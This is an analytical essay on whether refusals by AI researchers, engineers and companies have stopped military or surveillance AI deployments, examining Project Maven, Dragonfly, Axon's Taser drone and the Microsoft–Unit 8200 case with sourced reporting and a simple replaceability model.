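# Has researcher refusal ever stopped a military or surveillance AI deployment?

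## What refusal is, and what would count as stopping a deployment

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police get much of their artificial intelligence from private companies and universities, and some of the people who build it object to what it is for. Since 2018, researchers and engineers have signed letters, resigned, taken pledges and boycotted institutions to keep AI out of weapons, targeting and mass surveillance. Refusal here means declining, for reasons of conscience, to do, fund, publish or sell work for a given use.

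A deployment is the operational use of a system by a military, intelligence or police body, as distinct from a research project or a contract. It is hard to establish whether refusal has ever stopped one, because companies usually announce that they have dropped a contract but agencies rarely disclose that they have lost a capability. Often the agency loses no capability when a company withdraws. Google gave up its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, after a staff revolt in 2018, but the programme continued. In 2026, Maven's software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Google has since signed a new Pentagon contract despite another backlash, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*,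 judged that the employees' leverage now looks limited.

A policing capability can outlast a cancelled contract. PredPol sold American police departments software that forecast where crime would happen. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Palo Alto and other cities also dropped their contracts, but public records requests revealed that the company still had contracts with dozens of US cities. In 2023 SoundThinking, another supplier of police software, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the algorithms. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) traced 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and repeatedly found this pattern, which they call "reincarnation".

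### Who refuses, and how

In the simplest kind of refusal, one engineer declines a task and asks for another, or resigns. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in worker resistance to rank 37 kinds of action by risk and impact. They thought quitting in protest was far more effective than quitting quietly, and only slightly riskier. Quitting over principle may not be very rare. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers in general.

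Collective refusal mostly takes the form of letters, and occasionally of strikes. Strikers withhold their work, while a letter usually asks the employer to refuse and the signatories carry on working, so it is strictly a request for refusal, though resignations may follow. Belfield uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "voice" for trying to change an objectionable state of affairs and "exit" for leaving it. Abdalla's count of 153 worker actions at Google and Microsoft, taken from US newspapers up to March 2025, includes 33 petitions and other passive internal protests, and 33 anonymous leaks to the press. A leak is not a refusal, but staff need to know about a project before they can refuse to work on it. Only 22 of the 153 actions concerned Palestine or war, while pay, benefits and employment status were far more common subjects.

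A pledge is a refusal made before there is any contract to turn down. An academic boycott withholds collaboration from a whole institution. In April 2018, for instance, 50 signatories said they would stop working with any part of KAIST, a South Korean technical university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing lethal autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Once activated, such weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. KAIST soon said that it would not work on them.

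Companies refuse too, either by turning down a contract or by offering a product while ruling out certain uses of it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did the latter in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) points out that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time.

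"Researcher" is used broadly here to mean anyone with technical work or expert advice to withhold, such as an engineer who maintains a data pipeline or an outside adviser on a company's ethics board. Other writers also use broad categories. Belfield's "AI community" includes research engineers, faculty, graduate students and campaigners as well as scientists, and Abdalla counts contractors and company leaders as tech workers. The definition used here excludes residents, customers and civil liberties groups. Their protests may matter more than anything the engineers do, so they are covered later among the rival explanations. A company's refusal is a borderline case, because companies sometimes refuse in response to staff demands and sometimes for management's own reasons.

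### How a military buys AI

According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, federal agencies buy AI models, the infrastructure those models need, and the systems that use their outputs. These often come from different firms. An agency signs with a prime contractor, which is responsible for the whole system and hires subcontractors for parts of it. The software runs on a cloud host's servers and increasingly uses a general-purpose model from a separate supplier. In a November 2024 deal, Anthropic supplied Claude, the data-analysis company Palantir offered it to users through its AI platform, and Amazon's cloud division hosted it (IT Brew, 2024). These chains will probably lengthen. GovExec (2025) expected old defence primes such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon to increasingly partner with AI firms or buy from them.

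A firm's place in the contracting chain affects what it can refuse. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, notes that an AI company contracting directly with the Defense Department has different leverage from one whose model is built into a prime contractor's platform. According to Washington Technology, a supplier's power to limit use depends on the acquisition pathway, the type of contract and the negotiated terms. Those terms matter more in "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. Many recent AI deals are reportedly agreements of this kind.

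The chain also hides from people how their own work is used. Google's contract for Maven ran through a staffing company, ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) reported that this arrangement obscured the relationship from the public. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who left Google in 2018 in protest at its search-engine work for China, later searched federal procurement data and found no mention of Google in the Maven records. Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020) reports that he counted more than 5,000 subcontracts for Microsoft under contractors to federal agencies, and several hundred each for Amazon and Google.

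When one party leaves such a chain, most of the chain remains. The agency still has the need and the money, and the prime contractor still has a contract to fulfil, so it has a reason to look for a substitute. ECS had been Maven's primary support contractor since September 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD*, and it kept that role after Google left.

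How much an exit disrupts the rest of the chain depends on replaceability, meaning how readily others can do the refused work at similar speed, cost and quality. People close to a system can disagree about how replaceable something is. After President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic in 2026, one source told Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven software as well as replace Claude. But a source close to Palantir, quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, called swapping models "simple". It may well be quick to install another model but slow to rebuild whatever depended on the old one.

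### What can happen to the capability

Since the chain can survive an exit, the outcome to look at is what the user ends up with.

| Outcome | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Stopped | Nobody fields the capability for that user, as far as is known. |
| Replaced | The refusing party leaves and another supplier provides the same capability. |
| Delayed | The capability arrives later than it would have without the refusal. |
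| Restricted | The user fields the capability under limits that the refusal helped to secure. |
| No effect | The same supplier delivers the capability on time and without new limits. |

The words "for that user" matter because Johnson and colleagues count a product such as PredPol as abandoned if at least one customer gave it up. That is a fair standard for someone who wanted PredPol out of Los Angeles, but people who object to predictive policing anywhere would find it generous.

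The outcomes can also overlap. Suppose a border police force plans to fly drones from June that pick out small boats at night. Its prime contractor licenses a vision model from a small AI company. In March the company's engineers refuse to continue, and the company ends the licence. The contractor finds another model, and the drones fly in November. That is a replacement, with an apparent delay of five months. If the drones' batteries had failed their cold-weather tests and ruled out any flights before September, the refusal would account for only two of those months. If the engineers' protest had led the second supplier to insist on a ban on face matching, the outcome would count as restricted as well. And if the police had shelved the whole plan in April for lack of money, the capability would have stopped, but the engineers would have had little to do with it.

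### Tying an outcome to a refusal

Every real case raises the same three questions.

1. What exactly did people refuse: a task, a contract, a particular use, or all dealings with the customer?
2. What happened to the capability afterwards, whoever supplied it?
3. What else could explain the outcome?

The third is the most difficult. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. The company cited possible conflicts with its new AI principles, which its workers had demanded, and its lack of certain government certifications. Tech Inquiry, the non-profit that Poulson runs, adds that the contract was almost certain to go to Amazon or Microsoft, and concludes that Google withdrew mainly to limit the embarrassment of losing. Tech Inquiry is a critic of Google, but its explanation fits the facts about as well as the explanation that Google acted on principle,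 since a company that expects to lose a bid has good reason to cite its principles when it withdraws.

Studies of cancelled systems suggest that several causes usually contribute. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned, most of them in policing and welfare, and records every factor that seemed to contribute. Doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, legal action in 19, and a supplier's decision to withdraw the product in three. None of these systems is military AI, and the study has no separate category for staff refusal, so the three withdrawals can't be used to estimate how often refusal works. The mix of causes is still a reason to check for a failed pilot or a lawsuit before concluding that a refusal letter stopped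 a deployment.

The apparent cause of an abandonment also depends on where an investigator looks. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a public incident database and found ethical concerns in 81 of them. They then surveyed practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been. Ethical concerns came up in three of those 17 cases, and technical trouble during development in 14. The survey is tiny, but the contrast makes sense, since the database collects controversial systems, while a project quietly dropped because of poor data doesn't make the news. Stated reasons don't help much either. When Stanford took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for spreading misinformation, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

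Refusal may also have more effect than the record shows. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back from a technology, because weapons that were never built are easily forgotten. States abandoned most of the 30-odd nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Observers also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even where fear of the risks or public pressure contributed to the decision. Similarly, if a company never bids for a targeting contract because its managers expect employees to revolt, there will be no protest letter or recorded refusal.

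The best evidence would come from the buyer, such as a tender that drew no bids or an official's account of what the agency could no longer do. Military buyers seldom provide such evidence, and sometimes they withdraw what was already public. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon has confirmed deleting the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS. Any conclusion that refusal stopped a deployment, or that it had no effect, is therefore provisional.

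### The competing views

There are four views of what refusal achieves. The first is that the work moves to another supplier and the user barely notices. The second is that refusal can stop a project outright when the people refusing, or their employer, control something the project needs. The third is that refusal slowly changes norms, making certain uses disreputable and so shaping later rules and policies, even if it ends no particular contract. The fourth is that refusal backfires, because the work passes to people with fewer scruples and the objectors lose whatever influence they had.

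Another view is that refusal is a duty whatever its effect. An agency worker writing for the Tech Workers Coalition (2021) faced a contract to design software that soldiers could use to separate families more easily. Friends asked, "wouldn't they just hire another Agency?" The worker had no answer, but gave a different kind of reason for refusing: "I knew I didn't want a job contributing to making others' lives worse."

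## The view that refused work moves to another contractor: Project Maven

The question "Wouldn't they just hire another Agency?" summarizes the first view, which is that a refusal changes which contractor gets paid but not what the troops receive.

Maven is the best example for this view. The revolt at Google was large and public, and the company gave in. The programme then grew, and in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) considers it arguably the US military's most significant AI project to date.

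### Google's part in Maven

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. The project's first task was to build software that could identify objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved the project, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, managed it day to day. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year, made him the central figure in her history *Project Maven* (2026). She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that he saw Google as the "global A team". He tried to get DeepMind and then Google Brain, two of the company's AI research groups, but failed both times. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the work. Cukor wanted it to provide algorithms to identify what the drones filmed and a display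 to put the results on a map, "a kind of Google Earth for war".

Google won the 18-month contract in September 2017, through ECS Federal. Most staff outside the cloud division knew nothing about it until February 2018, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. The news site Gizmodo made it public in March. In Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, a Google spokesperson said that the company was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, for recognising objects in unclassified data, and that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". If that had been all, any contractor could have downloaded the same tools, but according to Manson, Cukor wanted much more.

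The size of the contract was also disputed. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that it was worth $9 million. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that Google expected it to be worth $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million, and The Intercept reported that the larger figure was per year. Greene later admitted in an internal email that she "did not always have accurate information".

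The staff letter asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 employees had signed by April, according to Fortune (2018), and more than 4,000 by June, about 5% of the full-time staff. Over 700 academics signed a separate letter. About a dozen employees resigned. One of them, the software developer Tyler Breisacher, complained mainly that management had not been open about the contract or how the military was using Google's software.

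Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that on 1 June Greene told her division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Google declined to renew the contract rather than cancelling it, and kept working on Maven for another nine months, during which its algorithms supported US operations in Afghanistan. This gave the Pentagon time to find another contractor.

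Google still had a part in Project Maven after its break with the programme in March 2019. That month Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company was taking over and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier, and Google had worked closely with the Pentagon on the handover. The Intercept, which obtained the email, could not establish who the new supplier was or how Google would be paid.

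### The air gap and the JEDI bid

Before the protest reached its height, a group of engineers in the cloud division had refused their managers' request to build an "air gap", which physically separates a customer's computers from all others on a network. Cloud companies normally keep many customers' data on shared machines, but agencies that handle secrets prefer to know which rack holds their data. Amazon and Microsoft already ran separate government clouds with "High" security certificates, which allowed them to hold sensitive or classified data, while Google had only reached "Moderate".

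The engineers told their superiors that they weren't persuaded the company should help the government wage war. Four current and former employees described the episode to Bloomberg but differed on how it ended. One said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the feature, while another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and the employees who spoke to Bloomberg credited them with setting off the wider protest over Maven.

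Unlike most of the people who signed the letter, these engineers withheld work, and their employer changed its plans. But the feature was not very hard to build, and Bloomberg's reporters thought Google could easily find other engineers to do it. By 2024 Google had built it and was selling an air-gapped cloud that the US government had cleared for top-secret data. It is impossible to tell how much the nine engineers delayed this. The Pentagon did not have to wait for Google, since it could buy the same thing from Amazon or Microsoft.

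The missing feature did matter to Google's chances of winning JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. In a statement to Fox Business, Google gave two reasons for withdrawing, its AI principles and its missing certifications (*Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*). Staff refusal may have contributed to both, since the protests had produced the principles and the nine had held up a feature that mattered for high-level certification. But Google was already behind its rivals on certification before anyone refused.

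Google also had a commercial complaint. A spokesman said it would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had opened the contract to several vendors, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in the blog post *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (pbokelly, 2018). That is hard to reconcile with a refusal of conscience, since the military would have used the cloud for the same purposes however many companies supplied it. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021. It is the only contract in this story that the buyer cancelled, and the obstacle was Amazon's lawsuit.

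### Who took over, and how the programme grew

Maven always had other suppliers besides Google. ECS Federal was the main support contractor. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its business with the government, received a prime award in 2018 worth $751.5 million, about fifty times what Google at first expected to earn. Cukor had also enlisted Microsoft and several startups. Google's exit put IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, which had all competed for its contract, "back in the running", according to PBS News Hour.

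People often say that Palantir took over from Google. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) repeated a report that Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video, under the internal name "Tron", and said the Pentagon "didn't have to look very far" for a successor. Manson's later, more detailed account treats the succession for the algorithms and for the display separately, because Cukor had wanted both from Google.

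After Google's contract ended, a small Seattle startup, Xnor.ai, kept the algorithms going, Manson told The Wire China, so for a time Maven still used the code that Google's staff had objected to. Xnor.ai may well have been the supplier that Walker left unnamed. In January 2020, Apple bought the startup and ended its work for the Pentagon, Wingfield and Gold reported in *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition*. Another startup, Clarifai, had been working on Maven at the same time, according to AppleInsider. Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft are now among the main suppliers of Maven's AI.

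Cukor asked Palantir, whose data software he had used in Afghanistan, to work on the display. The company needed some persuading because it wanted to analyse data and considered an interface a lesser job. Over six months, in competition with other firms, it developed a pilot for what became the Maven Smart System, the software through which US forces now use Maven. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Palantir had been losing its foothold at the Pentagon before Maven hired it. One member of the Maven team credited the project with bringing the company "back to life", though this is disputed.

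The money gives some idea of the growth.

| When | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $70 million | Initial funding for Maven |
| Fiscal 2020 | $221 million | Annual funding |
| Fiscal 2021 | $250 million | Annual request, which House and Senate negotiators agreed to fund |
| Before May 2025 | $480 million | Ceiling on the Maven Smart System contract |
| From May 2025 | $1.3 billion | New ceiling on that contract, running to 2029 |

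A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order over several years, so the last two rows don't compare directly with the annual sums above them. The Pentagon classifies Maven's budget, so current annual spending isn't public. But for fiscal 2021, the Pentagon requested as much for all of Maven as Google's executives had once hoped to earn from it each year.

A "programme of record" has its own dedicated funding, so it no longer depends on money found for experiments. Some accounts date Maven's move to that status to November 2023, and others to 2026. Both can be right, because they seem to refer to different parts of Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and drone imagery, took over much of the original computer-vision work and made its share a programme of record in 2023. The 2026 date refers to Palantir's Maven Smart System. In a letter of 9 March 2026,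 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, said that system would become a programme of record by the end of September, with the Army handling future contracts with Palantir.

By then the software was in use in every branch of the US armed forces, drew on more than 150 data feeds, and incorporated the work of more than 50 companies. An official at the geospatial agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that adding large language models had raised it to five thousand. In early April 2026, US Central Command said it had struck more than 12,000 targets in the war against Iran. It acknowledged using AI tools without naming them, and Manson's reporting identified Maven Smart System as one. In September the Pentagon's AI chief said the software had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing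 data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

How much of the bombing depended on Maven is less certain. The Spectator's *Accelerating the ‘kill chain’* (2026), a review of Manson's book, argues that pre-planning explains the opening flurry of strikes better than AI does, and that the pace afterwards was roughly the same as in Iraq in 2003. Manson also concedes that the number of targets struck on the first day may not have been due to AI. Despite these doubts about Maven's usefulness, nobody disputes that the military has the system, which the protesters of 2018 had wanted to keep their work out of.

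### What the Pentagon lost

The people who ran Maven took Google's departure seriously. Work said in June 2018 that it had "alarmed" him (Engadget, 2018). Tadjdeh's *Google Versus The Pentagon* reports that current and former officials feared "disastrous effects". Both were predictions made before the contract had run out, by people who wanted Google to stay. In 2026, Kraus, who had Manson's history to draw on, still calls the episode a "major setback".

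It is harder to say what the setback was. The clearest loss was Google as a partner, the one Cukor most wanted. He lost Google Cloud's engineers and the prospect that the company's best researchers might join later. But he "never got the team at Google that he wanted", Manson told The Wire China, because DeepMind and Google Brain had failed to respond before there was any protest. Those who knew Google's work thought well of it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, said in November 2019 that his team "got products we were very pleased with".

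The strongest claim that Google's exit delayed the work comes from a member of the Maven team. He wrote on LinkedIn that the ten civilians killed by a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, during the US withdrawal, "would have been alive" if the effort to put AI on military drone feeds "had not been delayed", and he blamed the resistance at Google. Maven had no part in the strike. He was defending his own project, and his claim requires both that the exit set the work back enough to matter more than two years after Google's contract ended and that better detection would have changed a decision commanders made under great pressure. Both are difficult to show. Manson reports the claim without endorsing it.

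A second disruption to Maven, which gets less attention, came in early 2020, when Apple ended Xnor.ai's work on the project. Xnor.ai had been maintaining Google's algorithms, and Maven lost it less than a year after losing Google. Apple had shown little interest in military contracts, but no public statement ties the decision to conscience, so it may not count as a refusal. The code had survived the handover from Google to Xnor.ai intact, but the next handover failed.

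Against this, Maven was expanding throughout the dispute. In 2018 the military was using it at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and was extending it from drone video to text, photographs and security cameras. Shanahan, looking back in 2019, did not describe a hole in the programme. He told an audience in Washington that Google's departure was "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine", and that it was better to have the problem then than on the verge of a war. According to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*, the lesson he drew was that the Pentagon and Google should have explained themselves sooner. (The Pentagon drew another. Not long after the controversy, it exempted Maven from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which is one reason why nobody outside can compare its progress before and after.)

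Most of the problems that held Maven back in these years had little to do with Google. Manson told Hendrix that the technology was "extremely shonky for years". Special operators in Somalia received the first algorithms in 2017, but found the flickering boxes on their screens so distracting that they disconnected the software. Even after improvements, more than half of the detections in early use were wrong. Military computers that predated cloud systems made every installation difficult. Indo-Pacific Command, whose rivalry with China had helped to inspire the project, was reluctant to adopt it. Algorithms trained on desert footage fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, and in Ukraine in 2022 they could not recognise tanks in the snow until suppliers retrained them on new images.

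Google's engineers might have solved some of these problems faster, but no supplier could have trained a model on pictures of Russian tanks in snow before the Pentagon had collected those pictures. A late algorithm delays a deployment only if everything else is ready, and in 2019 a lot was not. The evidence is consistent with a delay of some months, but also with almost none. The one insider who linked the delay to deaths is not quoted as saying how long it was.

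### A simple model of replaceability

Whether refusal is futile depends on more than whether another supplier will step in, but people who argue that it is futile usually stop once they have shown that one will.

Suppose that a user stands to get T months of use out of a system, and its supplier refuses to continue. With probability p, the user finds a replacement. The replacement arrives d months late and is worse by a fraction q, so that q = 0.1 makes each month of use worth a tenth less. If there is no replacement, the user loses all T months. If there is one, the user loses the d months of waiting, and then a fraction q of the T − d months that remain. Measured in months of full-quality use:

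Expected loss = (1 − p)T + p[d + q(T − d)]

Suppose a system would be used for five years (T = 60 months), and there is a 95% chance that someone else takes over the refused work, delivering a system six months late and 10% worse. The 5% chance that nobody takes over adds 0.05 × 60 = 3 months to the expected loss. If someone does, the user loses 6 months to the delay and the equivalent of 0.1 × 54 = 5.4 months to lower quality, which adds 0.95 × 11.4 ≈ 10.8 months. The total expected loss is 13.8 months, nearly a quarter of the system's useful life. These numbers are invented, like all those in the table, but they show that refusal can have a substantial effect even when someone else will probably do the work.

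| Replacement (T = 60 months) | p | d | q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely, slow and slightly worse | 0.95 | 6 | 0.1 | 13.8 months |
| Very likely, quick and just as good | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 months |
| Certain, slow and slightly worse | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 11.4 months |
| Certain, immediate and just as good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 months |

Only the last row shows no loss. Even when replacement is certain, the user loses almost a year if the replacement is slow and inferior. In the second row, most of the four-month loss comes from the small chance that nobody replaces the supplier.

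The air gap refusal comes close to the case in the table's last row. When nine people at Google declined to build the feature, the Pentagon lost little or nothing, because Amazon and Microsoft already had it and the certificates. A refusal by the only firm able to do the work would have a much larger effect.

Maven is harder to classify. Another contractor did take over the work, so the probability of replacement, p, is 1 in hindsight, though the officials who feared disaster in 2018 could not know that. For the algorithms, the delay, d, was probably near zero in March 2019 because Xnor.ai took over working code, but Apple later ended that arrangement and caused some further interruption. For the display, Cukor was already working with Palantir and others in 2018, before Google's contract ran out, which shortened any delay. The long notice period helped the Pentagon, and an abrupt exit in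 June 2018 would have made d larger.

The quality term, q, could be positive or negative. Cukor's first choice was Google, which suggests that he expected its work to be better. But Palantir needed the business and was willing to build what he asked for and keep improving it for years. If its display ended up 20% more useful than Google's would have been, q would be −0.2, and a six-month delay followed by 54 months of the better product would leave the user almost five months ahead. A refusal can therefore help the buyer by pushing it towards a more eager supplier, though nobody can measure whether this one did, because Google's version never reached maturity.

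The model also leaves out two things that matter for Maven. One is that a worse replacement can improve. If the replacement in the first row caught up after a year, the expected loss would fall from 13.8 months to about 9.8. The other is that some months of use are worth more than others, and a month of Maven in early 2019 was worth little to anyone. An early delay would therefore seem to matter little, unless it pushed back all later development too. A project that lost six months in 2019 and never made them up would have gone into the Ukraine war with software six months less mature. The argument in the LinkedIn post about Kabul depends on a delay of this kind. With Maven's budget growing and more companies joining, the programme had good opportunities to recover lost time, but this is inferred from the funding, and Manson's sources have not confirmed it.

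The first view's central claim, that the work moved to another contractor, holds up. The Pentagon got the capability, probably in better form than Google's managers had imagined in 2017. The stronger claim, that the refusal made no difference, doesn't follow, because a few months' delay to a targeting system is a real effect, whether one welcomes it or blames it for deaths.

### Google's return to defence work

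Google stayed in the defence business in 2018. When it announced the end of its Maven work, it did not commit to turning down other military AI contracts. C4ISRNET's *Clash of cultures?* reported at the time that the company was moving "full force" on other projects that could support military operations. Two days after Google withdrew from JEDI, Edwards (2018) relayed an interview in which Aileen Black, a Google executive, said the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts that allowed for several cloud suppliers. In November 2019, on stage with Shanahan, Walker said the Maven decision was about "a discrete contract" and had no bearing on Google's willingness to work with the military.

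In December 2022 the Pentagon split JEDI's successor, the multi-supplier contract Google had wanted, between Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. Manson describes how technology companies had meanwhile accommodated objectors by putting government work into separate units, staffing them partly with veterans, and telling anyone uncomfortable with the work to work elsewhere in the company. This satisfied some employees, and it also meant that fewer of the people close to a military project were likely to refuse to work on it.

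In 2025 Google dropped the promise in its AI principles not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. That July the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform offering chatbots to its military and civilian staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Google, whose exit had sent Cukor looking for other suppliers, was now a supplier the Pentagon could turn to when another company refused.

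## The view that refusal can stop a project: Dragonfly, Axon's drone and Microsoft's Israeli military contract

During Google's last months on Maven, the company's staff also protested against Dragonfly, a search engine for China that never launched. People who believe that refusal can stop a project often cite Dragonfly, along with a Taser-armed drone that the police supplier Axon shelved in 2022 and the cloud services that Microsoft withdrew from an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. They argue that some projects depend on something the objectors or their employer control, such as a dataset, a reputation or a data centre. The argument is stronger when that thing was hard to replace.

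### Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it stopped censoring results after a hacking attack and moved the service to Hong Kong. In 2017 it began building another censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. The Intercept revealed the project on 1 August 2018, two months after Google told its cloud staff that it would not renew the Maven contract.

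Dragonfly was a search app that would leave out websites blacklisted in China and return nothing for certain searches, including some about human rights and student protest. The prototype also enabled surveillance by tying each search to the user's phone number. Google planned to run the service with a Chinese company, and Jack Poulson, who resigned over the project, told US senators that a prototype interface would have let that company look up a person's searches by phone number. The Chinese police could then have demanded the records from the company.

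In August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and a role for staff in ethical reviews, but they did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly. Poulson resigned at the end of the month, one of about five people to do so by his count. In November a smaller group publicly called on Google to drop Dragonfly, and several hundred colleagues added their names. Hundreds of others signed an internal letter in favour of the project.

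Google's privacy staff probably did more damage to Dragonfly than the letters did. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory whose search box sent users to Baidu, the country's leading search engine. Google recorded their searches, and Dragonfly's engineers used the records to work out what people in China looked for and which results they would have to censor. The privacy staff, who would normally have reviewed such a use of data, learned of it from The Intercept's reporting and confronted the executives in charge. The engineers then had to stop using the records. They switched to searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were a poor guide to what people in China would search for. By December, The Intercept reported, Google had moved several groups of engineers to other work. In July 2019, Google vice-president Karan Bhatia told a Senate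 committee that the company had terminated the project.

The episode fits the second view well, because a few people with authority over a dataset took away data for which the engineers had no good substitute. But they were enforcing a company rule, so "refusal" slightly overstates what they did, and the account rests on The Intercept's anonymous sources. Google also had other reasons to stop. Vice-President Mike Pence publicly called on it to end Dragonfly in October 2018, members of both parties in Congress were attacking the project, and Beijing had not approved the service. Politics might well have ended Dragonfly even if every engineer had been happy to work on it.

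The Chinese authorities lost little. Chinese users already had censored search engines, including Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing, and Chinese law already required online services to tie accounts to real identities. The protests therefore helped stop Google's version of a capability that China had anyway. Dragonfly was a consumer product that no police or intelligence body was waiting to operate, so strictly speaking it wasn't a deployment. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, argued that Chinese users would have gained from it, for instance by finding reliable information about cancer treatments. The objectors did get what the November letter asked for, which was for Google not to take part.

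### Axon's Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and many of the body cameras that American police wear. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts to advise it on AI ethics. The board had no veto, but when it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras in 2019, Axon agreed to hold off.

Axon later asked the board about a trial in which a few police departments would fly drones armed with Tasers. After about a year of discussion, the board voted eight to four against it in spring 2022. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to station in places such as schools, with live camera feeds to guide them. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had just rejected. Members pleaded with the company to pull back, and nine of them, a majority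 of the board, resigned. Smith said on 5 June that Axon was pausing the work.

Those nine people wrote no code and held no data, but they could take away Axon's claim that independent experts were overseeing its riskier ideas. That claim was useful to a company that sells weapons and cameras to city governments. Their vote had not prevented the announcement, but their public exit coincided with a reversal within three days. Civil liberties groups and much of the press had also attacked the plan, so the resignations may only have added to the pressure on the company. Axon also had little to lose by pausing, since the drone was an early concept and no police department had bought one.

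Axon has moved further into drones since then. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones that police and military teams fly inside buildings, and in 2024 it bought Dedrone, which detects and tracks other people's drones. It also sells police departments a system for sending a camera drone to an emergency call ahead of officers. By the end of 2025 Axon had not put a Taser drone on sale, but that year a Texas start-up, Campus Guardian Angel, was offering schools remotely piloted drones that can ram an attacker or fire pepper gel. Florida had set aside money for a trial.

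The board's earlier success on facial recognition lasted about six years. The Associated Press reported that in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that detect the faces of roughly 7,000 people on a watch list. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the ethics board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or testing.

The Taser drone comes closer than Dragonfly to being a project that was really stopped. Axon dominates the market for Tasers and similar weapons, so no rival could easily have supplied the same thing. But Axon announced only a pause, and the police had never had the capability. The evidence supports the claim that the project has been stopped so far, and that the resignations were one of several causes.

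### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The Microsoft case is a much better test because an intelligence agency was already using the company's cloud when Microsoft withdrew part of it. The agency was Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, which is roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a segregated area within Azure, the company's cloud platform.

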